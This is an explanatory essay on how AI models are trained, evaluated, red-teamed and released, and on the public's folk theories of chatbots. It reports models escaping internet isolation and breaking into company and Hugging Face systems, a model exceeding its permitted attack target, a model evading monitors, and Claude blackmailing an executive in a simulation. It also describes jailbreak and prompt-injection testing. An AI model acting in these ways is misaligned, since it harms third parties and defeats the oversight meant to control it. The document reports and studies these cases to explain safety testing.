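# What the public believes about how AI models are tested and released, and what follows from those beliefs

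## The steps from training to release, and what a mental model is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the large language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Before the public can use a new model, the company trains it in several ways, tests it, attacks it to find weaknesses, adds safeguards, writes up the results and decides whether to release it. After release, the company keeps monitoring and changing the model. The whole sequence, including what happens after release, is the release pipeline.

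People outside these companies hold beliefs about the pipeline, often without having looked into it. They may suppose that some public body checks each model, or that nobody does. These beliefs can affect how much people trust an AI system, whom they blame when it causes harm, and how they react when a company publishes safety rules. No study appears to have asked members of the public to describe the whole sequence, so the evidence comes from opinion polls and research on single steps. Anyone reading it has to distinguish between what people believe happens, what they want to happen, and what does happen. The facts come first because they are needed to tell mistaken beliefs from sound ones.

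OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the running example. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. According to a Japanese news account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company divides a model's development and use into research, staff use and public release. A model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Other developers divide the stages differently, but the main steps are much the same.

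| Step | Who does it | What comes out | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer | A model that can continue text | Very little |
| Post-training | The developer | A model that follows instructions and policies | A general description |
| Staff use | The developer's employees | Experience of the model in real work | Nothing at the time, a summary later |
| Evaluations | The developer, sometimes outside testers | Scores, and an internal report on capabilities | The scores the developer publishes |
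| Red-teaming | Staff, attack programs, outside firms | Known weaknesses to repair | Summary figures, sometimes a tester's own report |
| Added safeguards | The developer | Filters, monitors, limits on access | An outline, plus the refusals users meet |
| System card | The developer | A public report on the tests | All of it, but not what the developer left out |
| Release decision | Company leadership, on advice | Approval, refusal or conditions | The outcome and the published reasons |
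| Staged release | The developer | Access for a few, then for many | The announcement |
| Monitoring | The developer | Alerts, investigations, blocked accounts | The cases the developer discloses |
| Updates | The developer | New versions | New or amended system cards |

### Training and staff use

A language model consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent manner and no policy on what to refuse. Outsiders learn little about this step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the public test report for a model that the company released on September 3, 2026, the most capable it had offered widely until then. Its training section describes the data in one sentence: OpenAI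 used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This is how OpenAI's models learn to write out a long chain of thought before answering, try different strategies, and detect their own mistakes. A good part of what the public would call safety is also trained in at this stage, rather than added to a finished model. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits for users under 18 and to resist malicious instructions from an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

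Training itself now needs safeguards. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI now trains its frontier models (the most capable ones) without an internet connection, monitors everything they produce, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also paused some training during 2026.

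Employees use a new model before customers do. OpenAI treats this step as a large change in risk, because the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The company therefore first tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and how easily a monitor can catch it if it does not. Some of this testing replays old work sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see what the new model does with them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also had a period of restricted use before most staff could have it as a coding agent.

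### Evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To estimate how much a model could help a determined abuser make a biological weapon, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available. A high score on this capability test is a worrying sign. OpenAI also tests the model's behavior by checking whether it declines dangerous requests, and in that case a high score is good.

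OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests whether a model has crossed one of two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented new route to such harm. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated evaluations, and the company decides beforehand what score on each would indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold. The biological tests, for instance, cover five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.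 OpenAI treats any one measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after release.

Behavioral test results can look more conclusive than they are. In one test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card's account of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

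In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file for the model to read. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program that it had kept out of Astra's training, so that the model could not do well just by recognizing old attacks. In a harder test, the attacker adapts over several turns and gets *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The number of attempts matters because a model that withstands 99 attacks in 100 has only about a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row, if the attempts are independent (0.99 to the power of 100). OpenAI reported that the share of prompt injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

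These jailbreak tests deliberately target the bare model. In the public product, the developer adds classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitors that track what the model does with its tools, and limits on who gets the riskiest abilities. OpenAI reasons that one layer of protection should hold when another fails. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives a recent example from outside tests of Astra's successor. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. SecureBio had under three weeks between getting access on October 26, 2026 and delivering its final report on November 13, but its testing still changed the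 product, which OpenAI released on November 17.

### The system card and the decision

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. The card for OpenAI's Astra covers jailbreaks, health advice, false statements, alignment and dangerous capabilities. It also lists outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent group. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers tell it to. The company also keeps correcting the card. On September 22, 2026, it revised Astra's health scores because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly.

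Readers of the card cannot check it. The developer chooses what goes in, and under the *Preparedness Framework* it may redact or summarize results to protect safety or intellectual property. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A developer that grants deeper access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI has begun to loosen these limits. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announces a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models and safeguards on site.

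The company decides whether to release a model. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules about which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a limit. OpenAI's framework also specifies who makes the release decision. The Capabilities Report and a second report on safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards, and it may seek opinions from outside experts. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

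There is also no pass mark. OpenAI describes the judgment on whether a model has reached a threshold as "holistic", meaning that the scores inform it but don't settle it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company must also record why it finds the risk acceptable, but it sets the acceptable level itself. It reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

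In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, Astra came close to that level in cybersecurity and OpenAI began rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI released Astra as its first model with a Critical rating, along with stricter isolation, encrypted model files and much wider monitoring. OpenAI both writes and applies the framework, and this episode can be read as the framework working as intended or as it failing to constrain the company.

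OpenAI has said it wants something more demanding. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so for now they are a goal.

### Staged release, monitoring and updates

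In a staged release, the developer gives a model to small or selected groups before everyone else. Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and then, over some days, to paying ChatGPT users and to businesses that build on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its strongest cybersecurity functions are reserved at first for a group of testers, and defenders will get wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. A developer can also keep access narrow for longer, as Anthropic did when it limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026.

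Release also brings in more companies. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it to users. With ChatGPT, the two are the same company, but the company behind the coding agent Devin became a deployer of Astra by putting it into its product on launch day. A person using such a product may not know whose model it contains, let alone which company ran which tests.

After release, OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company also uses AI agents and human reviewers to investigate misuse after it happens. They can connect evidence from several accounts, whereas a filter checks one request at a time. The public learns of this work when the company chooses to disclose a case or the law requires it to report one.

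The model also keeps changing after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an October update, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, eleven weeks after Astra's launch. A new version does not always go through the whole pipeline again. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, when OpenAI compresses or fine-tunes a model below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. OpenAI may also run what it calls lighter-touch evaluations for updates.

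### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no state or federal law in the US requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. State laws instead require developers to publish and report information and, in one case, to undergo audits.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first and took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm summary, sets out the main duties. The most advanced developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report concerns. Developers have 15 days to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature. The state does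 not grade the safety framework before a model is released. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and analysts at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit is different from a permit for each model, which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. That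 bill was only a proposal in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, but they still decide whether to release a model. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also write a safety framework and a report on each such model. OpenAI has committed to considering every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

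### Mental models and folk theories

Hardly anyone outside the industry knows all of these steps. People instead use a mental model, a working picture of how something operates, to predict and explain what it does. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their minds and try out actions on it before they act. A mental model can be wrong. In *Who's Thinking?*, Datta and Dickerson (2023) give the example of people pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing to bring the walk signal sooner, though in many cities the button does nothing. They note that people rely on their mental models of AI explanation tools to decide when to use such a tool and how much to trust its output. In 2023 they knew of no research on the general public's mental models of large language models.

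A folk theory is an informal, often widely shared explanation of how a technology works, built from experience and hearsay. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton found that many American householders thought of the thermostat as a valve, so that a higher setting would make the furnace run harder. Most furnaces of the time ran at one rate until the room reached the chosen temperature and then shut off, so turning the dial all the way up in a cold house warmed it no faster and could easily overheat it. But the same theory also led people to turn the dial down at night to save fuel, and this worked.

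False beliefs about the release pipeline can also help or harm the people who hold them. An American who wrongly thinks that a government office approved her chatbot comes to no harm when she asks it for a recipe, but the same belief could do her serious harm if she trusts the chatbot on a dose of medicine. Her neighbor wrongly thinks that AI companies test nothing at all, so he looks up the dose instead of trusting the chatbot.

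## How people think a chatbot is made

People's ideas about how a chatbot is tested depend on their ideas about what a chatbot is, how it learned to write, and where its answers come from. Many Americans are at least familiar with chatbots. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots, either in general or by brand, were named by 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 6% generative AI or large language models, and 3% search engines.

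Pew also found that 44% of adults had heard a lot about AI chatbots, up from 28% in August 2024, although 51% did not use them. Many people must get their picture of a chatbot from news, films and acquaintances. Technical vocabulary is less widely known. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". But people can understand how a chatbot works without knowing the abbreviation, so questions about the mechanism are more useful.

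### Learning and answering

The best poll on how people think chatbots work is from August 2025, when the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. The sample was weighted to match the national population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight's analysis dealt mainly with attitudes, but it published the full dataset, which *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used to examine what people understand. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how they do it.

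| Question | Answer | Share | What it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI learns to write | It "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles" | 39% | This is pretraining |
| How AI learns to write | "Programmers wrote down rules for how to write" | 33% | Developers do write policies on what a model should refuse |
| How AI learns to write | "People typed in answers to millions of questions" | 23% | Post-training uses some example answers written by people |
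| What AI does when it answers | "Looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% | Many products search the web or stored files first |
| What AI does when it answers | "Guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% | This is how the model produces text |
| What AI does when it answers | Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% | A product may show a fixed warning or refusal |
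| What AI does when it answers | A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | Staff may read some conversations afterward |

Some of the 45% may wrongly imagine a store of finished answers. Others may have watched a chatbot search the web and picked the option closest to what they saw. Even with a search tool, the model composes the reply and can misstate what it found.

The four shares for the question about how chatbots answer add up to 100%, so everyone counted in them chose one of the four options. When YouGov let people say they were unsure what "LLM" stood for, 48% did. Some of Searchlight's respondents were surely guessing. Blind guessing would give each option about 25%, close to the 28% for the correct answer, but it can't explain why 45% chose the database and only 6% the hidden human.

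Regular users of AI did no better on this question, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. Both they and college graduates did better on how AI learns. This may be because news stories often mention training data, while a chat window doesn't show how the answer is produced. A user types a question and gets a reply, much as with a search engine.

Claiming expertise in AI may be no better a sign of knowledge than using it often. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict regulation of advanced AI, compared Americans' scores on a knowledge test with their opinions. Frequent users, self-described experts and people in the tech industry tended to share the views of low scorers. Low scorers were also more inclined to rely on AI companies for guidance on how to develop the technology.

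Beliefs about errors follow a similar pattern. In the Searchlight data, 51% knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI made up. Another 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant the AI was overwhelmed by too many questions. Users were about as likely as non-users to know the right answer (49% against 52%).

*Bospar survey finds Americans confused about AI & brands* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a weaker poll, which described a confident wrong answer and asked 1,021 US adults to explain it. Coding errors or a filtering rule were blamed by 30%, bad data sources by 26%, and 23% chose hallucination, which the pollsters counted as correct. Bospar, a public relations firm, used AI models to help draft the questions. "Hallucination" also names the error more than it explains it, and bad data can contribute. Still, the two most popular answers are what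 we would expect from people who think programmers wrote the chatbot's rules or filled its database.

### Pictures in people's own words

Multiple-choice questions can suggest ideas that people didn't already have. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided this by asking "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and letting people answer in their own words. They told participants that accuracy did not matter. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they collected 11,790 usable answers from Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The sample matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, though people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with technology than most.

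The researchers used software to group similar answers and then refined the groups by hand, ending with 20 common metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%, an assistant and a robot at 8% each, and a library or encyclopedia at 5%. Search engines and libraries together make up 14%, far below the 45% who chose the database in Searchlight's survey. Both figures can be right, because someone who calls AI an assistant may still imagine it looking things up. But they suggest that people often accept the database description when it is offered, rather than thinking of it first.

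Some metaphors were about learning. One participant compared AI to a dog that learns tricks when its owner rewards it, which roughly describes reinforcement learning. Others described a child who absorbs what people around it do. Over the period, participants compared AI less often with computers and search engines and more often with teachers, friends and assistants. The share of metaphors that described AI as human-like rose by 34%.

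Interviews give a fuller account of how such a picture hangs together. In the early days of ChatGPT, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 of its users about privacy and had them explain, partly through drawings, what happened to the text they typed. The researchers identified three mental models of how answers arise:

- **Magic.** Four participants thought of a message going into a model or database and an answer coming out, with nothing definite in between. One said she had never thought about it before.
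- **A super searcher.** Eight thought ChatGPT broke the question into keywords, looked for them online or in a database, and combined the results. One of them expected keyword-matching rules, and another expected people to help produce the answers.
- **A stochastic parrot.** Six described a trained model that generates one word after another, with an element of chance, from the user's text and the words it has already produced. All six had technical backgrounds.

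The participants also held two views of how their conversations later improved ChatGPT. Eight thought their input only showed whether an answer was good, so that the system could give more answers like it. Ten thought their own words could become training data and influence the system's answers to other people. Two of those ten believed that the training improved only a personal version of the model. One had noticed that the answers got better during a conversation. The answers may well have improved, but a model can use the earlier part of a conversation without any change to its parameters.

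People combined these beliefs in different ways. Of the eight people who pictured the chatbot as a super searcher, four thought their input was a quality signal and four thought it was training data. So pollsters can't learn what people think about training by asking only how they think a chatbot answers.

The quality-signal view resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide post-training. But people who hold this view wrongly assume that the model doesn't learn from the text itself. One of them couldn't see how a zip code in her prompt might affect a future answer. Only three of the 19 participants raised the risk of a model memorizing and repeating private details before the interviewers did, and 14 didn't know they could keep their chats out of training.

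People who believe today that a chatbot company may train on their conversations are right, though their settings may prevent it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six leading developers' privacy policies, found that all six train on users' conversations. Anthropic required users to opt in until September 2025, when it began using chats unless people opted out.

### How the theories arise

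The interviews with ChatGPT users recorded what people believed more than how they came to believe it. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they built folk theories of chatbots in three ways: they interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from using chatbots, and compared chatbots to familiar objects. These theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what it is like, and what users can expect of it. They also affected how people used chatbots.

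People form ideas about how a chatbot is made from the words used to describe it, from using it, and from comparing it to familiar things, and all three can mislead. The word "learning" suggests a student who keeps improving, but a model's parameters stay fixed during ordinary use. People who use a chatbot see only the finished product, and comparing it to a library suggests that somebody chose its training texts as a librarian chooses books. Laypeople learn little in any of these ways about evaluations or red-teaming, which happen out of public view and have no obvious household equivalent.

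Children show a similar range. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), some children thought AI reasons with no particular mechanism, much like the adults who saw ChatGPT as magic. A fifth-grade girl said that AI "is programmed with knowledge". Others described a system that finds patterns in data, and older children in particular mentioned training. A sixth-grade girl said such systems need "a really big data set", which is closer to how pretraining works than the answer given by the third of American adults who told Searchlight that programmers wrote the rules.

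### The model and the product

Even the correct answer in Searchlight's survey is incomplete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes a pretrained model from the deployed system that people use. After post-training, the company adds standing instructions, search, stored memories, tools and filters. A separate setting determines how the product picks each word from the probabilities the model assigns.

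What is added to a model can matter as much as the model itself. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Chatbots do predict words, but a person who concludes from this that they can't do much else would underestimate what they can do with added tools.

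Lin lists six misconceptions, each with some truth in it. They are that language models:

1. are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots";
2. give the average of the internet;
3. merely memorize their training data;
4. remember everything about a user, or nothing;
5. have a safety filter that someone could lift off a neutral core;
6. think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

Zhang and colleagues used "stochastic parrot" for the most accurate mental model they found among users, while Lin counts it as a misconception. The two papers agree on the mechanism, but Lin objects to treating it as a complete account of what the system can do.

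The mistaken belief that a chatbot's restrictions are just a removable filter matters for safety. A company can switch off a product's separate filters, but post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no untouched original underneath. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Its official app blocks some political answers with filters on the company's servers, but the model also learned in training to avoid certain subjects. Independent groups have retrained or edited the model to refuse less often, while largely preserving its other abilities. Someone who tests the app and someone who tests a modified copy could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "DeepSeek".

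Users often have trouble telling where one part of a product ends and another begins. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with two chatbots and draw where their information went. ChatGPT used an extension from Expedia, a separate company, whereas Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service. Some participants treated a chatbot simply as the representative of its parent company. Participants generally had a simpler picture of how ChatGPT worked with Expedia than of how Gemini worked with Google's service, and they trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more. The study was about privacy, but a person who overlooks Expedia's part in a booking is also unlikely to ask who tested that part.

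Lin also argues that experts hold folk theories. "Folk" describes the kind of explanation, whatever the education of the person giving it, and a researcher can use a technical account at work and a slogan in an argument. As evidence, Lin examines the AI policies of scientific publishers. Some warn that a language model may reproduce long passages of existing text, which in Lin's view encourages people to think of the model as a lookup table and to overlook uncredited paraphrase. These policies are suggestive evidence, but a publisher can warn about copying without believing that a model only copies. Lin's examples show that such explanations circulate among experts, but not how many experts rely on them.

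### What each picture implies about testing

Nobody appears to have studied how people's mental pictures of a chatbot affect their ideas of testing it, so the links below are inferences from those pictures.

A chatbot has no list of answers to check, so testers try a sample of prompts and estimate how often it fails. A repair that works for one wording may not work for another. If a chatbot looked up answers in a database, staff could go through the entries and correct the wrong ones, and a corrected entry would stay correct however the user phrased the question. The work would be long but finite, so a company that released a chatbot with errors in it would look lazy.

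If a chatbot followed a script, testing would mean editing the script, and a harmful reply would mean that somebody wrote it on purpose or approved it without reading it. If programmers had written the chatbot's rules, a bad answer would come from a bug in a particular line of code, and testing would mean finding that line. Developers can seldom trace a model's bad answer to one line or one person, so an honest company might seem evasive to someone who expects it to name the cause. The 6% who think a human writes each answer might instead expect a company to vet its staff.

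People who see their input as a quality signal may think that users do much of the testing after release. Developers do learn from use, but this belief leaves out the work done before launch.

People who have no idea how a chatbot works, or who imagine that it works like a human, may judge it as they would a stranger, by its manner and its record. The literature review in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, who found that people with a computing background or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to say it, and found it uncanny. People who see such a reply as an error may ask why the tests missed it, but those who think the model acted on its own may doubt that any test could have helped.

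People who understand that a chatbot works by predicting words should find it easier to accept that tests can estimate how often it fails but can't guarantee that it won't. That understanding could also lead people to dismiss some tests. Someone who thinks a chatbot is just autocomplete may see an evaluation of whether it could help build a biological weapon as publicity. People who think a chatbot has a removable filter might suppose that safety tests examine only the filter, and that an "uncensored" version is the real model with only the filter removed.

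Even a well-informed person might test the wrong thing. Lin describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than that same group, a difference that chance could explain. In a later trial, doctors and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their views, and the doctors' accuracy reached 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin concludes that evaluators should test the system as people will use it. Few people who picture a chatbot as a single object are likely to think of that.

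Any of these inferences could be wrong, because people don't always act as their theories imply. Kempton's householders, for example, misunderstood how a thermostat works but still saved fuel at night. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database might expect it to be out of date and check every answer.

An experiment could settle much of this without deceiving anyone, because chatbots of all three main kinds exist. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a shop's help bot that retrieves stored answers, follows a script, or uses a language model. Everyone would then read that the bot had given a customer wrong safety advice. They would say how the company could have found the fault before release, whether someone had intended the answer, and whether a fix would also work if the question were reworded.

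*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) offers a way to check that participants understood what they had read. One group was given an explanation of how language models work, then asked whether the models generate text by predicting words, copying text, using search engines or following strict rules. In a study of testing, participants would also need to say, before reading anything, which kind of bot ChatGPT is, with "don't know" as an option, and answer the same questions about a fault in ChatGPT.

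If the inferences are right, people who think ChatGPT is a database will answer like those who read about the help bot, and will expect a single fix to work however a question is worded. If all the groups give similar answers, people's ideas about testing come from somewhere else, perhaps from what they know about medicines, cars and other products.

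## What people think safety testing can do

In an experiment published in June 2026, researchers asked Americans with no background in computer science how much testing can achieve. Participants, recruited through Prolific, answered six questions, three before reading some articles about AI and three afterward. Each question began "To what extent can testing an AI system" and ended with a different goal. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "to a very large extent", or could say they were unsure.

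| When asked | Goal | What testing can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Eliminate flaws | It finds some flaws but can't show that none remain |
| Before reading | Prevent hacking | It finds weaknesses to repair, though attackers keep inventing methods |
| Before reading | Prevent harm to people | It finds harmful behavior, but harm also depends on how people use the product |
| After reading | Prevent harmful use | It shows how often the safeguards hold against the attacks tried |
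| After reading | Prevent false statements | It estimates how often they occur on a chosen set of questions |
| After reading | Prevent unexpected outcomes | It brings some of them to light before release |

Testing can't reach any of these goals by itself. When a tester finds a fault, the developer still has to retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release. Someone who answers "to a large extent" may be counting both the test and the developer's response. Someone who answers "to a small extent" may hold the same views but be counting only the test, or may doubt that the company will act on the result.

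The researchers expected participants to know little about the subject beforehand. Many therefore probably formed their opinions on the spot, and such opinions should be easy to change. The researchers wanted to know whether reading about AI would change them.

### Whether reading about AI changes the answers

Each participant read one of five packets of seven or eight pages. Two packets described large language models, and two described recommendation systems, which choose the films Netflix suggests or the products Amazon shows. For each subject, one packet described the systems in human terms and the other avoided doing so. A model that "thinks about the problem" in one version might "process" it in the other. The fifth packet contained warnings about AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation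 in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The final sample was 815 participants, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

The researchers judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the reading had an effect, divided by their probability if it had none. A factor of 1 favors neither possibility. The researchers counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence of an effect, above 10 as strong evidence, and below one third as evidence of no effect. The calculation also needs an assumption about how large a real effect would be. For the questions on testing, they assumed roughly half a point on the five-point scale.

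Describing AI systems in human-like terms made no measurable difference to people's views of testing. The Bayes factors favored no effect for language models, recommendation systems, and the two combined. Similarly, participants in an earlier experiment with 954 people were no more likely to trust a product when its description made it sound human. A single news story that describes a model as thinking probably doesn't change what readers expect of a safety test, although years of such stories might.

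The warnings seemed to have more effect. People who read them became less confident in testing. The data were about 37 times more probable if these readers' views had changed than if they hadn't (Bayes factor = 36.87).

This result could come from the questions rather than the reading, because the questions before and after the reading were different and everyone got them in the same order. If people are more doubtful that testing can prevent false statements than that it can prevent hacking, their average answer will drop from the first survey to the second whatever they read in between. The Bayes factor compares the change among readers of the warnings with no change. A fairer comparison is with the change in the other four groups, who answered the same questions in the same order.

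The researchers also calculated p-values. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. It also allows a rough estimate of the size of the change. In a before-and-after comparison, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes equals *t*, the test statistic behind the p-value, divided by the square root of the number of people. For the warnings, a p-value of .001 implies a *t* of about 3.4, so with 97 people the average change was about 0.34 standard deviations.

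| Packet | People | P-value for the change in views of testing | Approximate size of the change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | 97 | .001 | 0.34 |
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | .009 | 0.20 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | below .001 | at least 0.26 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | .002 | 0.23 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | .011 | 0.19 |

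The answers changed in every group, including among people who had read about film and shopping recommendations. The most likely reason is that the second set of questions drew lower answers from everyone. In that case, the warnings account for only the difference between 0.34 and the average of the other groups, which is about an eighth of a standard deviation. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. But p-values don't show the direction of a change, so if the other groups became more confident in testing, the warnings had a larger effect than the Bayes factor suggests.

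The same problem seems to affect the experiment's questions about losing control of AI. Answers changed strongly in all four groups that read neutral explainers (p-values below .001), but not clearly among readers of the warnings (.092). The difference between the questions asked before and after reading explains this better than the texts do, since explainers about online shopping are unlikely to change people's minds about losing control of AI when an article on catastrophic risks does not. Before reading, participants considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterward they considered much stronger ones, such as that people might become unable to turn an advanced system off. Readers of neutral explainers would naturally agree less with the stronger statements, and the warnings may have offset that drop.

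Two sets of questions avoid this problem, because participants answered the same questions before and after reading. Among those who read the warnings, the data favored no overall change in views on whether AI will replace human workers (by a factor of 7.01). The same readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324). So people's views of AI can shift in a single session, but there is only weak evidence that the warnings changed their views of testing. The researchers recommend shuffling the questions in future studies, which would settle the matter with little effort.

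The same participants also ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system were when AI caused harm. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave wrong information about allergies and a customer had a life-threatening reaction. In another, a student copied a wrong answer into his homework. The warnings barely affected these rankings. The data favored no change by a factor of 4.83 for users and 3.27 for developers and deployers, while the result for the AI system was inconclusive. Reading about catastrophe can apparently make people view AI more negatively without changing whom they hold responsible for more ordinary harms.

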